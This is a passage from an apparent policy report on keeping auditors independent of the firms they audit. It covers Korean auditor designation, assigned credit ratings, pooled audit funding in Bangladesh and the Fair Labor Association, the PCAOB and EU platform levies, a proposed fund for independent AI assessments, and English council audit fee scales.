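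*Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) used difference-in-differences, as the Italian studies did, and found that audit quality improved on average during designation. The improvement was larger where auditors put in more effort. Quality fell when companies finished their three years of designation and went back to choosing their own auditors.

The same study found that designated companies were no better audited than companies that had freely chosen an auditor and kept it for the same length of time, which makes it harder to credit the regulator's choice of auditor. Together with the finding about long-serving predecessors, this suggests that much of the benefit came from having a new auditor. But that can't be the whole explanation, because audit quality fell when designation ended and companies changed auditors again. The next auditor may have worked fewer hours for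 a lower fee, or needed time to learn the business. The study found no significant difference between companies that changed auditors because designation had ended and those that changed for other reasons, so the drop may be an ordinary effect of changing auditors.

The case for designation in Korea is therefore weaker than the case for the whole package in Gujarat. Designation probably helps companies with an entrenched auditor, especially if the new auditor works longer hours. A rotation rule might achieve some of the same benefit while letting the company choose its auditor, and the Korean studies give little reason to think it would do much worse.

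In 2022, designated companies complained to the FSS about high fees and intensive audits, according to Ji's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests*. The complaint about intensive audits could mean that the scheme was working. Investors said that transparency had improved, but they disliked the frequent rule changes.

### Fee cutting after the return to free choice

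The first companies to complete three years with a designated auditor chose their own auditors again for 2023. *Does Excellence in Corporate Governance Restrain Audit Fee Discounting After the Termination* (2025) found that they immediately obtained significant fee discounts. The discounts were smaller at companies with an audit committee, which somewhat supports giving well-governed companies more freedom to choose their auditors.

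Herald Business (2026) describes large accounting firms as playing a "chicken game", undercutting one another to win the biggest business groups as clients. According to Asia Economy's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies... FSS Vows Zero Tolerance* (2026), the average audit fee for listed companies fell from 265 million won (roughly $174,000) in 2023 to 252 million in 2025. The 2026 average was 246 million, but it covers only companies whose financial year ends in December. These FSS figures can't be combined into one trend with the 283 million won reported for 2021, which comes from a different series.

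Fees have fallen by about 7% in total since 2023 but have kept most of their earlier increase, even though many companies can choose their auditor again. This suggests that the permanent reforms explain more of the increase than the companies' complaints imply. However, about a third of listed companies on the two main markets still have a designated auditor, and general inflation would also have pushed fees up.

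The fee cuts are less reassuring because companies that paid less also got less auditing. Jeon reports in *이찬진 금감원장 "회계 감리주기 단축 추진…고의 분식회계 무관용 제재"* that the average fee and the average number of audit hours both fell by 4.5% between 2022 and 2025, with hours dropping from 2,458 to 2,348. The price of an hour therefore stayed at about 107,000 won.

Some of the missing hours may reflect greater efficiency. According to Jeon, in *금융위, 공인회계사 인력 수급 안정화 추진…AI 영향·수습난 고려*, clients have been demanding lower fees because auditors now use AI. But when the FSS met accounting firms in June 2026, the firms, which have an interest in higher fees, said that checking the AI's work took substantial time and that it was too early to know whether the savings would cover the fee cuts. The FSS would need to inspect the audits to find out whether fewer hours had let more errors through.

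The FSS now reviews a listed company's accounts only about once every 20 years, while the company's managers usually stay for three to five. This keeps p low in the earlier model, so an auditor that has agreed to do too little work is unlikely to face a review while the same managers are in charge. The FSS wants to shorten the interval to ten years for companies on Kospi, the main market, and five for those on Kosdaq, the market for smaller growth companies, and is hiring more inspectors to do so.

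### What the Korean regulator plans to change

Companies have campaigned against the six-year rule almost from the start. In 2023, the Korean Accounting Association considered two milder versions, one that let companies choose their own auditor for nine years instead of six and one that cut the designated years from three to two. The four largest accounting firms took no side, while small and medium-sized firms wanted to keep the existing rule, perhaps because designation brings them clients they would otherwise struggle to win. Asia Economy's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* (2023) gave insufficient research as one reason to expect no change. The authorities kept the general rule and later added the deferral for well-governed companies.

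They originally planned to keep the scheme until at least 2028, by which time every listed company would have had a designated auditor once, and then decide whether to continue it. In November 2026, Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026) reported that a review from first principles would begin in 2027. The regulator's decision is difficult because studies have not clearly shown that designation improves audits, but audit fees and hours have been falling since companies began to leave the scheme.

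Other changes are moving faster. Under a plan announced in February 2026, the Financial Services Commission will prioritize inspecting audits whose hours fall below the standard or the previous year's total. If it confirms that an audit was poor, it will replace the auditor with one it designates. The largest accounting firms will need committees, made up mostly of outside experts, to oversee audit quality. The commission also wants to extend the second route to more large unlisted companies, including those where embezzlement has occurred.

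The matching rule would depend more on audit quality. Asia Economy's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality* (2026) explains that draft rules published by the commission in July 2026 would let medium-sized accounting firms with top quality marks audit larger companies than their group allows. These firms would need 1.5 times the usual capacity to pay damages. The reform could give large companies a wider choice of auditors and smaller firms a reason to do careful work. It also gives much weight to the regulator's quality marks. The February plan would include audited companies' opinions in the assessment, which could let a client influence the future work of an auditor that had been strict with it.

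### The American plan to assign credit ratings

The American proposal covered structured finance, meaning securities built from pools of mortgages or other loans. Issuers had been able to shop for ratings, and after the 2008 crisis Senator Al Franken proposed that a board supervised by the SEC assign a rating agency to each new security. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the SEC to study the idea first and then set up an assignment system by rule, to the extent it judged this necessary or appropriate. Any such system had to prevent the issuer, sponsor and underwriter from choosing the agency for the initial rating.

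SEC staff delivered the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered the costs and benefits of three options: an assignment system, a different way of paying rating agencies, and changes to an existing programme under the SEC's Rule 17g-5. That programme lets agencies that the issuer has not hired see the information given to the one it has, so that they can publish competing ratings. The staff did not choose among the three options and recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss them.

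Assignment in this market faces serious objections. As under a lottery, a good reputation would matter less, unless the board rewarded accurate agencies with more assignments. Accuracy is hard to measure because highly rated securities rarely default in good years and then default together in a crisis, so a careless agency can look as good as a careful one for a decade. Investors might also mistake an assigned rating for an official endorsement and do less checking of their own. Finally, the board would have few agencies to choose from. The Congressional Research Service (2021) counted only nine registered agencies, and the choice would be narrower if the board wanted experience with a particular kind of security.

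Even a random draw between three agencies would stop an issuer from taking its business to the most generous one, so none of these problems is a reason to let the issuer choose. It was harder to know whether assigned agencies would put enough effort into their ratings without competition, and the United States had no trial like Gujarat's to help answer the question.

The SEC held the roundtable on 14 May 2013. In 2014 it adopted many new rules for rating agencies and amended its rule on conflicts of interest, but it did not create the board or any other assignment system. The Congressional Research Service found in 2021 that issuers still typically paid for their ratings. The law let the SEC decide whether to act, so the SEC could comply by only studying the proposal.

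### The European Commission's question

The European Commission's 2010 idea went further than the Korean scheme, since a third party would have controlled the auditor's pay and length of service as well as the appointment. Hamilton (2010) describes the audit under this plan as a "statutory inspection". The auditor would be more like a factory inspector than a professional adviser with a client.

In *Future Audit Policy*, a briefing for the think tank cep, Van Roosebeke argued that audit quality could be secured without regulators assigning audits. He preferred disclosure rules and a cap on the share of an auditor's income that could come from one client. Such a cap makes an auditor less dependent on any single client, but it does little to protect an auditor whose reputation for strictness puts off many clients at once. The European Parliament had also rejected third-party appointment, and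 large investors later opposed it in Britain.

The European Union's audit reform of 2014 left the appointment with shareholders, who voted on the company's proposal. The audit committee had to recommend at least two candidates and say which it preferred. For banks, insurers and listed companies, the reform required a change of auditor after ten years, though member states could allow up to twenty if the company held a public tender. It also banned auditors from selling these clients many kinds of consulting and capped the fees for the rest.

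The ten-year limit deals with the long relationships that seem to have done the most harm in Korea, where replacing an auditor after six years or more brought an improvement. It costs less than designation because accounting firms still compete on price. But the company runs the competition and can still prefer the bidder it expects to be easiest to work with.

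## Paying auditors from a central fee pool

A Korean company with a designated auditor still negotiates the fee and pays the auditor directly. A central fee pool ends both practices by paying auditors from a levy on firms. Research money funded the pool in Gujarat, but several industries have permanent levies. Some of these levies fund a supervisor, while each firm still hires its own auditor.

### How the money travels

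Suppose the pollution regulator sets up a pool for the dye works and its neighbours. Before the year starts, it publishes a budget for audits and bills each plant for a share. The plants pay into an account held by a separate trust. The trust then orders an audit of the dye works from a laboratory that the plant did not choose. The laboratory sends its report to the regulator and its invoice to the trust. An official at the trust checks that the laboratory measured every chimney in the contract, then pays the invoice whether the results are good or bad. The trust does not need the plant manager's signature to order the audit or pay for it.

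The manager can no longer withhold payment and, because the trust also chooses the laboratory, he can't threaten to hire another one. But the laboratory now depends on the trust, so the plants can still put pressure on it by acting together. Suppose it carries out 50 audits a year for the pool, and keeping each one is worth $1,000 to it. A single manager can't take away that income, but a board made up of plant managers could drop the laboratory and cost it $50,000. The plants could also agree to cut the budget so far that no laboratory had time to measure properly.

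### Dividing the bill

A hypothetical pool of 100 plants has a budget of $100,000, of which $80,000 goes to routine audits, $12,000 to follow-up visits and $8,000 to administration. The dye works produces 1.5% of the plants' combined output. The regulator counts it among 20 high-risk plants because it burns coal. The table shows its bill under four kinds of levy, both after a clean report and after a report of excess dust that leads to a $600 follow-up visit.

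| Levy base | Bill after a clean report | Bill after a bad report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, the same for every plant | $1,000 | $1,000 | Heavy for small plants |
| Size, by share of output | $1,500 | $1,500 | Large, clean plants subsidise the rest |
| Risk, with high-risk plants paying double | $1,667 | $1,667 | Plants will dispute their risk class |
| Audit cost, plus an equal share of administration | $880 | $1,480 | The bill rises with the findings |

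With the levy on size, the calculation is

bill = budget × (plant's output / all plants' output) = $100,000 × 0.015 = $1,500

Nothing in it comes from the auditor's report. If follow-up visits across the pool cost $6,000 more than budgeted, next year's levies rise to cover the overrun, and the dye works pays $90 of it. It would pay the same $90 even if all the follow-ups had been at other plants.

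The levy on risk keeps this property only if the regulator sets the risk class from facts such as fuel and process. If the regulator used last year's dust readings, an honest report could roughly double a plant's bill. The manager would then have a reason to pressure the laboratory again, though with less leverage over it. Charging each firm the actual cost of its audit is fair in one sense, since plants that require more work pay more, but it also means the firm pays for every extra hour of investigation.

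### Factory inspections in Bangladesh

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. It housed five garment factories that supplied Western brands. According to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020), nearly all of those brands used their own staff and commercial auditing firms to inspect suppliers, and none had identified or corrected the structural flaws.

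Brands and trade unions responded with the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety In Bangladesh*, under which the signatories financed a joint inspection programme and had to make their suppliers accept it. Each company contributed an "equitable share" of up to $500,000 a year for five years (Retail Council of Canada, 2018). A chief safety inspector selected and directed the factory inspectors. The text published by the French campaign group Éthique sur l'étiquette gives companies and unions an equal number of steering committee seats, up to three each. The committee approved the budget, so the brands could not cut it without votes from the unions or the neutral chair.

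This pool pays auditors with fees from the brands that buy the clothes, and the factories under inspection pay no levy. In the global factory data, inspectors recorded more violations when the brand paid than when the factory did. Under the pool, no single brand pays for any particular inspection.

The levy rises with a brand's purchases from Bangladesh and, in the middle bands, with the number of factories it uses. Under the International Accord's *2023 Bangladesh CSSP Annual Signatory Fees Year 3* (2025), a brand that buys between $100 million and $250 million of goods pays $18,000 for 2026 if it uses up to 25 factories and $40,000 if it uses more than 75. Inspection costs rise with the number of factories, but that number doesn't depend on what inspectors find, so the levy avoids the weakness of one based on audit cost. The top band starts at $500 million and has a fee of $84,000. A brand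 at the bottom of that band pays about 0.017% of its purchases, and one that buys ten times as much pays a tenth of that rate. Signatories also pay a separate fee, up to $57,750 in 2026, for the international body that oversees the country programmes (International Accord, 2025).

The Bangladesh fee has fallen steeply. The International Accord's *2023 Bangladesh CSSP Annual Signatory Fees Year 1* (2024) set the top band at $210,000 for 14 months, or $180,000 a year, more than twice the 2026 figure. Factories may need fewer visits now that they have made many of the repairs, or the brands may want to spend less. A brand can't get a discount by complaining about an inspector, but lower fees for every brand would also reduce how much inspectors can do.

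Inspections found more than 140,000 hazards at over 1,600 factories, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories*. The consortium helps oversee the agreement, so it isn't a neutral source, but the contrast with the earlier audits is large. Pooled payment can't explain all of the difference, because the new inspectors also had a different job. They checked columns, wiring and fire exits, and an auditor with a labour checklist might have missed a cracked column no matter who paid him.

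Since 2020, factory owners have also helped run the body that inspects their buildings. That year the RMG Sustainability Council, a joint body of Bangladeshi industry, global brands and unions, took over the Accord's operations. The council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) describes its approach as "customer-centric", an odd phrase for a safety inspectorate. The phrase may only mean helpful service, and owners who help run the scheme may carry out repairs sooner. But the factories' representatives now have a say over inspectors that they lacked under the original committee.

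### Assigned assessors at the Fair Labor Association

The Fair Labor Association (FLA), an American non-profit, checks working conditions in the supply chains of clothing brands and of firms that make goods with university logos. Its *Charter Document* (2021) separates the FLA's income into two streams. Member companies pay annual dues based on their revenue. They also pay a subsidiary, FLA IEM LLC, the cost of outside assessments at their own factories. The subsidiary returns unused money or carries it over to the next period.

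FLA staff decide which factories to visit, using risk factors and random sampling, and assign the assessors. The company can't pick a friendly assessor or withhold the fee. But its money pays for its own audits, so the subsidiary works more like an escrow account than a true pool. The company must also pay for visits to verify that a factory has fixed serious violations, so a bad report can raise its bill, as in the last row of the table.

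The board has six members from business, six from labour and campaign groups, six from universities, and a chair. Setting the budget and dues takes a simple majority of the whole board, which the business members can't reach alone. Changing the share of factories that assessors visit takes two-thirds of each group, so three business members can block any increase and three labour members can block any cut. This makes the existing inspection rate hard to change, which matters if that rate is low. The charter starts it at 5% of a company's factories. If staff chose entirely at random each year, a factory would get a visit about once every 20 years.

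The FLA also limits assessors' other ties. An assessor can't examine a factory where it has done labour-compliance work in the past 12 months. Other services to the same company normally disqualify an assessor if they brought in more than $100,000 over two years or made up a quarter of its income, but the executive director can waive this rule. According to the FLA's *Assessments*, it had 96 approved assessors in 22 countries in January 2026. The FLA's board approves them, so an assessor that wants steady work has to satisfy the FLA. The rules look sound, but we can't tell from them how much the assessors miss.

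### Levies that pay for a supervisor

Two larger levies are not used to pay auditors. In the United States, listed companies and securities brokers pay an accounting support fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, created the fee, and companies pay roughly in proportion to their stock-market value. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

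According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB drafts a budget, the SEC comments on it, the PCAOB's board adopts it and the SEC approves it. The fee can't exceed the expenses that the law allows the PCAOB to recover. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports a budget of $362.1 million, of which the fee provides $306.0 million. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers pay the rest.

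No company can punish the PCAOB for a harsh inspection by refusing to pay, but the total it collects is open to political pressure. The 2026 budget was 9.4% smaller than the previous year's and the fee 18.4% smaller, and the PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax" on companies and called the budget a significant part of his agency's oversight. A general law to limit federal spending also froze $20.6 million of the PCAOB's budget in 2026, even though most of the PCAOB's money comes from companies rather than taxpayers.

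The European Union's levy on large online platforms also pays a supervisor, the European Commission. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission extra powers over platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU population each month. These services must also undergo outside audits, but they hire and pay the auditors themselves.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) explains how it shares out the cost.

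1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year.
2. It divides that sum among the services according to their monthly users in the EU and the number of days each was under supervision.
3. It caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income.
4. It charges whatever the cap removes to providers that are still below their caps, until nothing remains.
5. It later compares the estimate with the actual cost and adjusts a future year's fee by the difference.

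A provider's fee rises with its size and doesn't depend on how many violations the Commission finds. The fourth step protects the budget when some providers can't pay. It also means that a provider with no profit owes nothing, however many users it has. That could soon matter for AI, because AI developers can run at a loss for years while they grow, and the Commission has started to list their products. It added ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

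The European Commission levied €54.8 million in fees in 2025, and every provider paid on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission had expected its 2025 work to cost €58.2 million but spent €42.6 million, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. The surplus will reduce the fees that fund its work in 2027.

Providers counted their users in different ways, and some kept their figures confidential, so the Commission used estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers that platforms reported. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that a common method was lawful and sensible, since the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But it ruled that the Commission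 should have set out the method in a delegated act, rather than only attaching it to each fee decision. A delegated act is a type of regulation that requires consultation with national experts and that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

The court therefore annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in September 2025, but it did not question the companies' duty to pay. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), it kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to correct the procedure. The Commission appealed, which postpones that deadline. By the time of the Commission's 2026 report, eleven cases about the fees were pending, including the two appeals. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services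 Act* (2026) found that, as of November 2026, the Commission had still not adopted a delegated act on counting users.

The same article shows how far honest counts can differ. The company behind Stripchat, a pornographic site, reported about 31 million monthly users in 2023, under the threshold of 45 million. The Commission counted about 62 million. The designers of a levy should decide how to measure its base before sending the first bill, and preferably choose a base that someone other than the payer can measure.

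### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pool that would pay for audits directly. Leading AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists would also donate. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer could not withhold the fee or switch to another evaluator. Evaluators would need a record of testing AI systems and good security, and would have to stop evaluating a developer after a set period.

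Koivula and Tlaie put the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They note that this is in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American listed company. The sums are now bigger. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, gives the combined plans of four companies after their first-quarter results:

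0.0005 × $725 billion = $362.5 million

That total averages about $91 million per company and happens to match the PCAOB's whole budget for 2026. Amazon later raised its planned spending to about $220 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*), which would make its contribution $110 million.

These figures are too high because they apply the rate to total capital spending. Amazon's total includes warehouses, delivery equipment, and computers that it rents to customers for ordinary business software. If half of the $220 billion went to general-purpose AI, Amazon would owe $55 million. Koivula and Tlaie's range also seems to be based on total spending, so it is probably too high as well.

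A levy based on capital spending can also charge a developer too little. A developer that rents its computers records the rent as a running cost, while the cloud company that bought the machines records the capital spending. The developer could then train one of the most capable models and owe the fund very little. A levy on the cost of computing for AI, whether the developer owns or rents the machines, would match the need for audits more closely. But the fund would need confidential figures from each company and would probably face disputes like those over Europe's user counts.

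### Keeping a pool funded and independent

Koivula and Tlaie address underfunding by setting contributions as a percentage of spending on AI, so they rise automatically with that spending and nobody has to renegotiate them each year. Contributions would also fall in a slump, when a company short of money may be tempted to cut corners on safety. The EU's method is safer because the Commission first estimates the cost of the work, then divides it among the companies it charges. A pool could combine the two methods by using the percentage in normal years and guaranteeing a minimum budget. It should also have a reserve for long investigations, so that an evaluator that finds something worrying late in the budget year doesn't have to stop for lack of money.

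Free riding is a harder problem for a voluntary fund. A company that stays out still benefits if the fund's work raises public trust in AI, and it avoids both the levy and the scrutiny. Legal levies solve this by making payment compulsory, and the EU charges interest on late payments. Private schemes use partial substitutes. Universities affiliated with the FLA require firms that use their logos to take part. Companies that signed the Accord accepted arbitration, and courts in their home countries could enforce the awards. Koivula and Tlaie hope that, with strong liability laws in place, insurers will offer lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible assessments. They concede that insurance is difficult when a single failure could affect the whole world at once. Their plan would start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which suits companies already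 willing to take part but does little about the rest.

A pool among competitors can also raise antitrust problems. If AI developers agree what they will pay evaluators, they may be acting as a buyers' cartel, and if they jointly refuse to use a strict evaluator, they may be organising a boycott. They could also use meetings about the fund to exchange product plans. Koivula and Tlaie would address this by having the independent non-profit administer the money, which should help as long as the non-profit sets prices and picks evaluators itself. A levy imposed by a legislature would be less of a problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

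The companies that fund a pool may also come to control it. One defence is to give other groups enough votes to outweigh them, as the Accord and the FLA do. Another is to refuse their money. The Worker Rights Consortium has taken funding from universities, charities and government agencies but not from clothing brands, which means giving up the richest source. An AI pool that needs hundreds of millions of dollars a year could hardly refuse developers' money, but it could keep developers out of decisions about particular audits and publish every change to the budget and to the list of evaluators.

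Koivula and Tlaie add a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. The sanctions would be weak in a voluntary fund, because the heaviest available is expulsion, which would also end the company's payments and its audits.

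## Fixed fees and bans on fee negotiation

A pool determines who pays the auditor, but someone must still set the fee. If a laboratory is assigned to the dye works by lottery but the two sides negotiate the price, the manager can still overpay in return for leniency or offer too little for a thorough inspection. He can bargain again once the work has begun. For example, if the first dust reading looks odd, the engineer may need a second afternoon to repeat it, and the manager can refuse to pay for it.

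Sometimes the auditor has the upper hand instead, as at Korean companies that must accept a designated auditor but still negotiate the fee.

### Four rules about the fee

Four different rules limit this bargaining, and each leaves the manager of the dye works some room.

| Rule | What it stops | What the manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No fee contingent on the result | A contract that pays $1,500 for a clean report and $500 for a bad one | Haggle over a flat price, or pay a strict laboratory late |
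| Payment upfront, whatever the result | Withholding the fee after reading the report | Bargain the price down before the visit |
| Published scale of fees | An odd price that nobody notices | Agree a different price, if the scale is only a guide |
| Ban on negotiation | Any price except the one an outsider has set | Pick a lenient laboratory, if the choice is still his |

The ban on contingent fees is the easiest to evade, because the manager and auditor can agree informally to what the contract can't include. Upfront payment is harder to evade, since the manager has to pay before he knows the result. A ban on negotiation also has to cover discounts, refunds and paid extras, or they will bargain over those instead.

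None of these rules stops auditor shopping, as New York's fixed-price car emissions tests showed.

### Building a scale of fees

Whoever sets the fee has to estimate what a proper audit costs. For a pollution audit, a simple formula is

fee = (hours × hourly rate + tests + travel) × (1 + margin)

A visit to the dye works costs $800: 12 hours at $40, $240 of laboratory tests and $80 of travel. A margin of 25% makes the fee $1,000. A nearby textile mill has four chimneys and its own water treatment plant, so it needs 30 hours and $720 of tests. At the same hourly rate and travel cost, a visit there costs $2,000, and the fee should be $2,500. Now suppose the regulator, for simplicity, charges both plants the average fee.

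| | Dye works | Textile mill |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a proper visit | $800 | $2,000 |
| Fee adjusted for the work | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Flat fee | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| Laboratory's profit under the flat fee | $950 | −$250 |

The flat fee raises the same $3,500 in total, but the dye works pays $750 too much and the mill $750 too little. A laboratory sent to the mill loses money if it measures everything. If it skips two of the chimneys and half the other work, its costs fall to $1,040 and it makes a $710 profit. Laboratories that can turn down work will turn down the mill. Gujarat also paid a flat fee, but its 45,000 rupees was more than a thorough audit cost even at the textile plants, so the fee covered the harder jobs at the expense of overpaying for the easier ones.

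Wales's public auditor, Audit Wales (2025), similarly bases its fees on its own costs, the mix of skills an audit needs and the estimated number of days. The rate and the number of days can move in opposite directions. For 2025–26, it raised its rates by less than 1.7%, but a review of its audit method let it cut fees for auditing accounts by an average of 3%.

A fee scale can't anticipate every change in the work. If the mill installs another boiler, the laboratory may need five more hours and $100 of extra tests, which adds $375 to the fee, including the margin. A third party should have to approve the increase, because otherwise the mill and the laboratory would be negotiating the fee again. In England, auditors are supposed to discuss extra fees with the council first, but PSAA's *2025/26 audit fee scale* explains that PSAA reviews every request, even if the two sides have already agreed.

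### Scale fees for English councils

That central body is Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company the government has named to appoint auditors for councils, police forces and fire services in England. Its scheme followed the 2015 abolition of the Audit Commission, the public body that had overseen local audit. A council may appoint its own auditor, but nearly all have joined the scheme. PSAA chooses an audit firm for each council that joins, sets the fee and monitors the firm's independence.

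Audit firms collect the fees on PSAA's behalf. Under PSAA's *2023/24 audit fee scale*, they collect them in four instalments tied to the progress of the work, such as completing half of the planned hours. No instalment depends on whether the auditor approves the accounts. PSAA sets the scale to cover what it owes the firms plus its own costs, and periodically returns any surplus to the councils, according to *The 2025/26 fee scale*.

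A council in the scheme therefore can't pick its auditor, bargain over the scale fee or hold back payment because it dislikes a report. Firms still compete on price, but in a national tender for multi-year contracts. This is one of the most complete separations of auditor and client anywhere, and it should have produced independent audits, but for several years most councils didn't get their audits on time.

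### How the scale fell behind the work

When PSAA set the fee scale for 2020/21, it reported that most councils' fees were 65% lower than in 2011/12. Some of the fall had harmless causes, including a smaller Audit Commission, more efficient audits and lower overheads at PSAA. But PSAA also credited "keen pricing" by firms in successive tenders. According to the local government ministry, MHCLG, a government-commissioned review by Sir Tony Redmond found that local audit fees had fallen by 40% while audit fees for central government and the largest listed companies had risen by 20%.

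Meanwhile, each audit required more work. After the collapse of Carillion, a construction company, and the accounting scandal at the café chain Patisserie Valerie, regulators demanded more thorough audits everywhere, including at councils. The fee scale couldn't keep up, partly because PSAA had to set each year's fees before the financial year began, more than a year before auditors started the work. When it set the 2020/21 fees, it had incomplete figures for the 2018/19 audits and none for 2019/20.

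MHCLG's *Redmond Review response* (2021) concluded that scale fees no longer reliably estimated the cost of an audit. Officials who drafted the rules in 2015 expected only a few councils to need fee variations, but by 2021 most did. Peters, a journalist at the local government magazine *The MJ*, reported that the audit firm EY wanted 120% on top of Stevenage council's scale fee of £49,283, which would have brought the total to about £108,000. The request doesn't show which figure was right, but it does show that the scale fee could be a poor guide to what an auditor would ask for.

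PSAA approved fee variations at the end of the audit, so a firm did the extra work before knowing whether it would be paid for it. That arrangement is tolerable for a few unusual cases but is a poor way to fund a large part of the work.

### How far low fees caused the backlog

The first four figures below come from *Progress update* (2023) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament. The last comes from Eichler's *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (2026).

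| Accounts for | Local bodies that published audited accounts on time |
|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 97% |
| 2019–20 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 1% |

The years aren't perfectly comparable, because the government repeatedly changed the deadline. Auditors had about two months to audit the 2020–21 accounts and four months for 2021–22. Even with the extra time, they completed only 12% of the 2021–22 audits by the deadline, and by November 2022 they had yet to issue 632 opinions to councils.

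Low fees may have contributed to late publication, but they don't neatly explain its timing. Fees had been falling since about 2012, and nearly every council still published on time in 2015–16. Other problems followed within a few years. The government set an earlier deadline from 2017–18, and the pandemic disrupted the accounts for 2019–20. Councils were short of finance staff, and some had made complicated deals that took auditors a long time to examine. PSAA also lists a shortage of skilled auditors and heavier regulatory requirements among the obstacles. A former district auditor wrote in The MJ that auditors changed their behaviour after January 2022, when their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, imposed its first fine for a local audit.

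The backlog also caused further delays. An auditor who hasn't finished last year's accounts has trouble starting this year's, because this year's opening balances are last year's closing balances.

Low fees probably reduced the supply of auditors gradually. A firm has little reason to train people for work that pays badly, and council audit is so specialised that the firm can't easily borrow staff from elsewhere. By 2021, most of the partners qualified to sign off local audits were over 50. The register listed 98 qualified partners in spring 2021 and, despite 20 new registrations, only 99 when the NAO reported in January 2023. A gradual loss of capacity would explain how the system could run for several years on low fees and then fail when the workload rose. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but no study has separated the effect of fees from that of other causes, including the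 pandemic and vacancies in council finance departments, which higher fees would not have prevented.

### The price goes up

PSAA held a new tender in 2022 for audits from 2023/24 to 2027/28. Price counted for a fifth of each bid's score, down from half in the previous tender. Even so, PSAA at first found firms for only 96.5% of the work, and needed a second round to cover most of the rest. PSAA (2023) put the resulting increase in total fees at 151%. Peters, in *Warning of £75m audit fee increase*, reports that total fees were expected to rise from £50 million to £125 million.

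This was a huge increase, but it started from a low base. A council that paid £100,000 in 2011/12 would typically have paid about £35,000 by 2020/21. If its fee then rose by 151%, the result would be

£35,000 × 2.51 = £87,850

which is still below the 2011/12 fee, before any allowance for inflation. The comparison is rough, since the auditor's job changed over those years, but it suggests that much of the increase reversed earlier cuts.

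Higher fees did not bring a quick recovery. By the end of September 2025, 18 months after the financial year ended, auditors had delivered 435 of 460 opinions on the 2023/24 accounts, according to PSAA (2025). That count includes audits that gave residents very little information, because the government had set final dates for overdue audits in 2024, and auditors who couldn't finish in time issued disclaimers, which are statements that they lacked the evidence to give an opinion. In June 2026, the NAO disclaimed the accounts of the whole British public sector for the third year running because it lacked assurance about English councils, as Public Finance's *NAO disclaims Whole of Government Accounts opinion again because of local audit* (2026) reported.

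The government also allocated up to £49 million over two years to cover the extra cost of repairing the gap, according to *Audit build-back grant 2024 to 2025*. *Survey reveals audit still struggling* (Lepper, 2026) quotes PSAA's chair, Bill Butler, who told MPs in June 2026 that local audit had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency". The slow recovery is consistent with a shortage of people, because higher fees can attract trainees but they need years to become partners.

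### One body for the fee and the workload

The government's strategy, *Local audit reform*, gives most of the system to a new public body, the Local Audit Office. The office opened on 1 December 2026 and will take on its responsibilities, including appointing auditors, in stages until April 2027. PSAA's *2026/27 auditor appointments and audit fee scale* (2026) is therefore probably its last scale. It raises fees by 3% for inflation and an average of 1.5% for additional work.

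The new office will also control the code that sets out what auditors must do. Under the old arrangement, the NAO wrote the code, the Financial Reporting Council judged the quality of the work and PSAA set the price, so one body could add to auditors' hours without being responsible for the fee. PSAA considers the amount of work the main thing to reduce, and expects its successor to have more freedom to set and vary fees. Combining these powers should make the price match the work more closely, but an office under pressure to cut fees could then do so by asking auditors to check less.

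Some details are still undecided. In *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), published the day before the launch, MHCLG asks for views on future publication deadlines and on what to do with any surplus that PSAA holds.

### Upfront fees for rating agencies

A 2008 US agreement set a milder rule, under which rating agencies were paid for their initial review of a mortgage security whatever the result. Before the agreement, they did this review unpaid, and only an agency that the bank then chose earned anything, so an agency that gave a strict first opinion risked earning nothing.

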